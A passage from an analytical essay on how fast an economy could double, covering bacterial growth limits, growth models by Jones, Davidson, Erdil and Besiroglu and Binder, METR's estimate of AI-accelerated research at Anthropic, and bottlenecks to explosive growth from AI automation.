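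England thinks *E. coli* could perhaps grow dramatically faster without releasing more heat. The speeds of particular chemical reactions, including those in the ribosomes that build its proteins, probably limit its growth well before heat does. He told MIT News, in *How quickly can a bacterium grow*, that bacteria are unlikely to have evolved to grow as fast as possible, because copying themselves is only one of many things they need to do.

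Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the formula isn't a general limit on growth and decay at all. In England's derivation, decay means going back to the exact ingredients the copy came from. Kolchinsky extends the formula to a population of n copies and gets

entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln(n).

This would have to hold for every n, however large, so each copy would have to produce infinite entropy. He concludes that nothing can both copy itself and decay back into its ingredients at constant rates per copy.

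Real organisms do have roughly constant death rates, but they die by decaying into waste, not by copying in reverse. Kolchinsky argues that the decay rate therefore can't be used, in general, to infer how much energy copying dissipates. England had assumed that decay into waste is always faster than a true reversal, so that the measured decay rate could be used in place of the unknown reversal rate. For RNA, this assumption can be wrong. When one by-product of copying is plentiful, reversal can take about a minute per bond, while ordinary decay takes years.

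*E. coli* cells die at a rate of about 0.0005 per generation. At that rate, the formula requires only 7.6 units of entropy per new cell. The cell actually produces about 330 billion, so this kind of limit has no practical effect on it. Kolchinsky's objection seems right to me, and he uses the same physical theory as England. But their dispute doesn't bear on whether the doubling time has a lower bound, because neither version gives one.

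Energy can still limit speed more directly. If each copy releases a certain amount of heat, copying faster means releasing heat faster. By England's figures, a kilogram of dividing *E. coli* (dry mass) gives off about 4 kilowatts, more than most electric kettles. With a fixed supply of power, twice as many bacteria could divide only half as fast. So as an economy approaches the limit of its energy supply, that limit also sets a minimum doubling time. People currently use only about 1/9,000 as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight, so this minimum is still very short.

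Bacteria show that a self-copying system can double in 20 minutes, about 500,000 times faster than the world economy, but they are otherwise a poor model for an economy. They grow in broth that already contains amino acids and sugar, while an economy has to mine, refine and transport its own materials. A bacterium is also only a few thousandths of a millimetre long, so molecules can drift across it in a fraction of a second.

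*The industrial explosion*, an essay about robots that build more robots, uses biological analogies to suggest that the shortest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks. One commenter objected that there is no reason to expect evolution to have found the fastest possible doubling time. This is a fair objection to treating biology as a lower bound, but it doesn't make it more likely that a whole industrial economy could double almost as fast as a bacterium.

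### How far below twenty years

A lower bound on the doubling time is principled if it follows from physics and would hold for any technology. Only the speed of light and the supply of energy set such bounds, and for an economy of today's size, both bounds are far below twenty years.

| Limit or observed case | Doubling time | Compared with 20 years | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight surviving children per woman | 12.5 years | 1.6 times shorter | Growth that needs more people |
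| Catch-up growth (observed) | 7 years | 3 times shorter | Whole societies using existing technology |
| Saving all output | 2.3 years | 9 times shorter | Equipment worth three years of output |
| One-year construction delay | About 3 months | 80 times shorter | Loops that can't avoid the delay |
| *E. coli* (observed) | 20 minutes | 500,000 times shorter | Single cells in rich broth |
| Light crossing the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 10 billion times shorter | Anything that needs contact across the planet |

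The lower bounds closest to twenty years all depend on people or on particular kinds of equipment. They are avoidable in principle, but they still limit an economy that can't yet avoid them. No whole economy has demonstrated a doubling time far below seven years, though physics would allow enormously shorter ones. Where the practical lower bound lies within that range depends mainly on whether growth remains limited by the time it takes to raise children, build factories and finish slow experiments. If it does, and the bound is about five years, even Roodman's curve would give only an 11-fold rise in output over the next thirty years before growth levelled off at about 14% a year. That is faster than any large country has grown for long, but slow enough that a person could see several doublings in one career.

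## Feedback loops that run through machines instead of people

The time it takes to raise a child limits growth only while people do the work. Machines that could do everything a worker does would remove that limit, so economists who write about AI often return to the old loop between people and ideas.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy dates the break in that loop to about 1880 in developed countries, when fertility began to fall even as incomes rose. World population growth kept accelerating until the 1960s because most people lived outside those countries. Building more machines doesn't depend on people wanting more children, so if machines could do the work, output could again pay for more workers and inventors.

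### Restoring the missing link

In Jones's equation, technology grows at a rate of g × R / A^(1 − φ), where R is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. While researchers are people, a larger research budget eventually just raises their pay. If machines can do the research, then

R = research budget / cost of a machine researcher,

and the budget can grow with output.

How much output grows depends on what goes into producing it. Suppose that

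output = A × K^β,

where K stands for everything that output can buy more of, and β measures how strongly output responds to it. Today K is mostly buildings and equipment, and β is about a third. If machines could do all the work, K would include the workforce, and β would be close to one. Land and other fixed resources would account for the rest.

If K grows in proportion to output, output is proportional to A^(1/(1 − β)). Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling of technology makes the next percentage improvement 8.6 times as hard to find. Growth therefore speeds up only if a doubling of technology raises output, and with it the number of machine researchers, by a factor of more than 8.6.

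| β | Rise in output when technology doubles | Growth of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.8-fold | Slows |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | Slows |
| 0.68 | 8.6-fold | Stays constant |
| 0.8 | 32-fold | Speeds up |
| 0.9 | 1,000-fold | Speeds up |

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the same break-even point of 0.68, so fixed resources could account for almost a third of output without stopping the acceleration. The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore isn't a good reason to dismiss a loop that runs through machines. The much more demanding assumption is that machines can replace workers in both production and research.

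Many of the models Davidson reviews require only that some number of machines, perhaps a very large number, can replace any worker.

### Growth of 30% a year

Davidson's 2021 report defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, which would double it in about 2.6 years. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold but compare output with its highest level in any earlier year, so that recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

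They also argue that growth could pass 30% a year without new technology, just by building digital workers quickly. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If each such system does the work of an average American worker, and the economy invests a fifth of its output in machines and digital workers, a share Western countries have often saved, output grows by 30% a year. But if a digital worker costs $150,000, the same formula gives only 6% a year, before subtracting wear and tear.

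Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, wrote partly to test objections. He gives little weight to the objection that 30% growth is far outside the observed range, because the same reasoning would have ruled out the growth of 1900. He takes three others more seriously: no large sector was growing anywhere near that fast, a few essential tasks might be hard to automate, and bottlenecks such as regulation, mining, transport or slow experiments might hold back growth. He thinks it less than 50% likely that one of these bottlenecks would prevent 30% growth, but says he spent very little time on the question.

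Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments and find none decisive. They think regulation could prevent explosive growth, although this would probably take lasting cooperation between countries that each have a lot to gain from defecting. They criticize the other objections mainly because many come without an estimate of how low the supposed limit is. This criticism is fair when someone claims that physics rules out fast growth, but an objection too vague to set a limit can still be a good reason for uncertainty.

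In his report's conclusion, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it has this effect. In an appendix to the same report, he gives a figure of about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even. By contrast, every expert in a survey that Davidson cites was 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average through 2100. The survey showed them growth rates only from 1900 onwards and did not mention AI.

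### Research fields that speed one another up

The simple model above treats technology as one thing, but AI might automate some kinds of research long before others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, therefore models several research sectors. In this model, automation strengthens a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one sector speeds up research in others, and an economic feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

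A small example shows why the combination matters. Suppose machines do all the research, and each doubling of research effort eventually produces

- 0.6 doublings in the efficiency of AI software,
- 0.3 doublings in the efficiency of chips, and
- 0.2 doublings in the research budget.

Each of these gains makes it possible to run more machine researchers, who can work in either field. One doubling of effort therefore leads to 1.1 further doublings, which lead to another 1.21, and every round is larger than the last. With the software gains alone, the rounds would be 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and so on, and progress would slow to a stop after a total of 1.5 further doublings. So growth can explode as long as the returns from all fields add up to more than one, even if no single field could sustain an explosion.

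*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, describes growth as explosive when each dollar the economy spends on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

Partial automation weakens these loops. If machines do 5% of the work in chip research, doubling their number raises research effort by only about 3.5%. The return from chips in the example then falls from 0.3 to 0.015. If the budget loop weakens in the same proportion, the total is 0.625, and progress peters out almost as quickly as it would with software alone.

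Davidson and colleagues get a far more dramatic result from a simulation that they call simple and calibrate to trends in AI progress. It reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5% automated. In an example like the one above, 5% automation elsewhere could make the difference only if software's own return were already close to one. The result therefore probably depends heavily on how productive software research is assumed to be.

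There is some evidence that the return to software research is high. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which corresponds to a return above one. If this is right, AI systems that fully automated AI development might produce far better systems within months, even with no additional computing power.

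But researchers also had more and more chips for experiments during those years, so some of the progress that the comparison attributes to additional researchers may have come from additional chips. Suppose that research effort depends equally on researchers and chips. Doubling the researchers while the number of chips stays fixed then raises effort by only 41%, and the loop accelerates only if each doubling of effort yields more than two doublings of software efficiency. Better software could partly offset the shortage of chips by letting the same chips run more experiments. The size of that offset may be the most important unknown in the argument about software.

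### How quickly factories could copy themselves

Most of the economy, unlike software, can't grow without new factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast physical production could grow if AI and robots did all the work. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which list what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder then applies a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could expand together, each supplying what the others need.

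Physical output would then double roughly every year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the rate would hardly change, because they would make up only a small part of the economy's output.

Binder's estimated doubling time is shorter than the 2.3 years an economy would need if it saved all its output, had buildings and machines worth three years of production, and lost 3% of their value each year. For an economy that saves all its output to double in a year, its buildings and machines can be worth at most about 1.4 years of production. That lower figure is more plausible for Binder's economy, which makes mainly machinery, materials and energy and needs few homes or shops. The estimate is also close to Forethought's rough figure of one year for an economy with free labour.

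Robot production is currently growing much more slowly, doubling about every three years on average across different kinds of robot, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. New factories take time to build, and supplies of high-precision reducers, the gear units in robot joints, currently limit humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That limit is about 30 times current production, so reaching it would take nearly 15 years at the average pace, or about five if production doubled every year.

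| What doubles | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly robot production | About 3 years | Present trend |
| Computing capacity | About 2 years | Assumption in a 2001 model by Hanson |
| US electricity generation | About 4 years, then 2 | Binder's build-out after human-level AI arrives |
| Physical output | 20 months | Full automation, half of output reinvested |
| Physical output | About 1 year | Full automation, everything reinvested |

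The bottom two rows apply only after the economy has built a large automated sector. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them.

Binder also assumes that technology stays at its 2017 level, so physical output grows exponentially, with a much shorter but constant doubling time. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) likewise consider the case in which only production is automated and machines can copy themselves. Growth that keeps speeding up requires something more, such as machines that also do research. The two cases can be assessed separately, because a doubling time of a year or two doesn't depend on estimates of how hard ideas are to find.

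### Faster AI research and slow productivity growth

The best current evidence for a research loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

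The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment. The conclusion depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds, which a single rise in speed can't establish. A loop with a return above one would produce such a rise, but so would a loop with a return of 0.6, which would speed research up only for a while. Telling the two apart will take several more measurements, preferably including some from periods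 when the supply of chips was growing slowly.

The US economy as a whole has barely changed pace. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (revised up from 2.1%), compared with an average of 2.2% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour doubles in 29 years at 2.4% and in 32 years at 2.2%. In manufacturing, where an industrial loop would presumably show up early, output per hour fell by 0.1%.

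These findings are compatible, mostly because AI research is a small part of the economy. Suppose a sector producing 0.5% of national output raises its productivity growth from 20% to 40% a year. National productivity growth then rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the difference between the first and revised estimates for 2026. In Hanson's model, too, a new sector grows quickly for a long time before it noticeably changes total output.

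METR and the Bureau of Labor Statistics also measure different things. METR estimates how quickly models get better at tasks that mostly have clear answers. The Bureau measures output per hour, which rises when businesses use those models to produce more. That may require new software, training, equipment and sometimes a regulator's permission. A company that hasn't yet worked out how to use its current model may find a new one hardly more useful, even if it does twice as well on a benchmark.

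Davidson cites a 2017 argument by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that a technology's economic effects can lag decades behind its cutting edge, and that national statistics can understate its long-term importance. The lag seems plausible, but people can also use it to excuse any disappointing figure by saying that a large effect hasn't arrived yet. The productivity data are fairly good evidence that AI has not yet transformed production in general, but very weak evidence about what it will do in ten years.

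A more careful way to look for early signs is to check several statistics together. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests of whether information technology was leading the United States towards explosive growth, using variables such as wages, investment and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. On data up to 2014, five tests showed no movement in that direction, and the other two pointed to explosive growth only around 2100. A similar indicator, workers' share of the output of nonfarm businesses, has since fallen to a record low, reaching 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. We would expect this if machines were replacing labour, but a falling labour share has many other possible causes.

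### Tasks that only people can do

The most important objection to all these models is that a few tasks may resist automation and hold back everything else. Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, discusses a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which growth depends on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. For example, building car bodies ten times faster doesn't produce more cars if a person still has to inspect every car at the old speed.

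Suppose people divide their working time evenly among 20 essential tasks, and machines learn to do 19 of them. If everyone moves to the remaining task, the economy can produce 20 times as much before it runs short of workers. Binder uses this arithmetic to argue that bottlenecks matter less than people think, since machines would probably master the last task by then. But if output doubles every year, it grows 20-fold in a little over four years, which is a short time to solve a task that every earlier attempt had failed to automate. The arithmetic also assumes that anyone can do the remaining work. If it requires surgeons or experienced chip engineers, the economy runs short of workers much sooner.

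This kind of bottleneck limits output, but the limit rises each time machines take over more of the remaining work. In this example, output can keep doubling every year only if the share of work that needs people halves every year, from 5% to less than 0.2% in five years. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result in their own model if automation advances fast enough. So one task that is hard to automate doesn't make explosive growth impossible. The remaining question is how quickly bottlenecks disappear, and nobody has good data on that.

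Research has bottlenecks of its own. If people still do a tenth of the work in a research project and can't do it any faster, the project can never go more than ten times as fast, however fast the machines are. METR's estimate of a twofold speedup is well below such a limit, so it can't show whether the limit exists. Training a new model can also take months, and better ideas about training that come up in that time have to wait for the next model.

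Construction delays seem less serious. Binder's estimate already includes them, and Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years in building digital workers reduce growth only slightly. Such delays are a good reason to doubt that industry could double every month, but they give little reason to expect it to keep doubling every 20 years.

Physical production could also grow explosively without GWP doing the same. As goods get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and growth in total output depends on those shares. Suppose that production of manufactured goods doubles every year while everything else grows by 2%. If manufactured goods are 20% of spending, total output grows by about 22% a year. If their share falls to 5%, total output grows by only 7%. This is one reason Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. An economy could therefore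 fall far short of Davidson's 30% threshold while its factories, power stations and weapons multiplied faster than they ever have in any country.

### What the old loop says about a new one

People who forecast 30% growth seem to be claiming a break with the past, because extrapolating the last century of research doesn't lead to it. Davidson replies that such growth would in one sense return to an older pattern, because AI that could replace workers would restore the old link from output to labour.

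The historical record probably helps most by providing at least one case in which a feedback loop of this kind seems to have produced a very large acceleration, which stopped after output no longer led to more people. Without that case, the argument for explosive growth from AI would rest on equations with no historical example. The evidence has all the weaknesses of the ancient data, and Kremer's model doesn't explain everything about the industrial revolution, but the case still makes the basic mechanism more credible.

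The historical record is much less helpful about speed. Historical estimates of the scale effect (B) come from a loop in which people needed land and took about 20 years to grow up. Machines need chips, power and materials, and factories can build them in weeks or months. There is no good reason to expect B to be the same for both loops, so estimates of how fast a machine loop could run have to come from other sources, such as input-output tables and measurements inside AI companies.

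Historical curves are no better at predicting dates. Davidson calculates that Roodman's model gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30%. But he notes that such models typically imply that growth should already be about 7% a year. When he changes the model to start from the actual rate of about 3.5%, explosive growth arrives about 40 years later. Neither version includes any information about AI, which would determine whether the loop closes at all.

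History also provides some evidence for the bottleneck objection. Machines took over most farm work, weaving and calculation in the richest countries, yet income per person there has grown by about 2% a year since about 1900. Davidson replies that AI would have to automate work much faster and more widely than machines have so far, and that in the models, full automation has very different effects from more partial automation. This is reasonable, but the past century has many examples of partial automation and none of full automation. If AI never fully automates work, Davidson's theory predicts that growth will slow this century.
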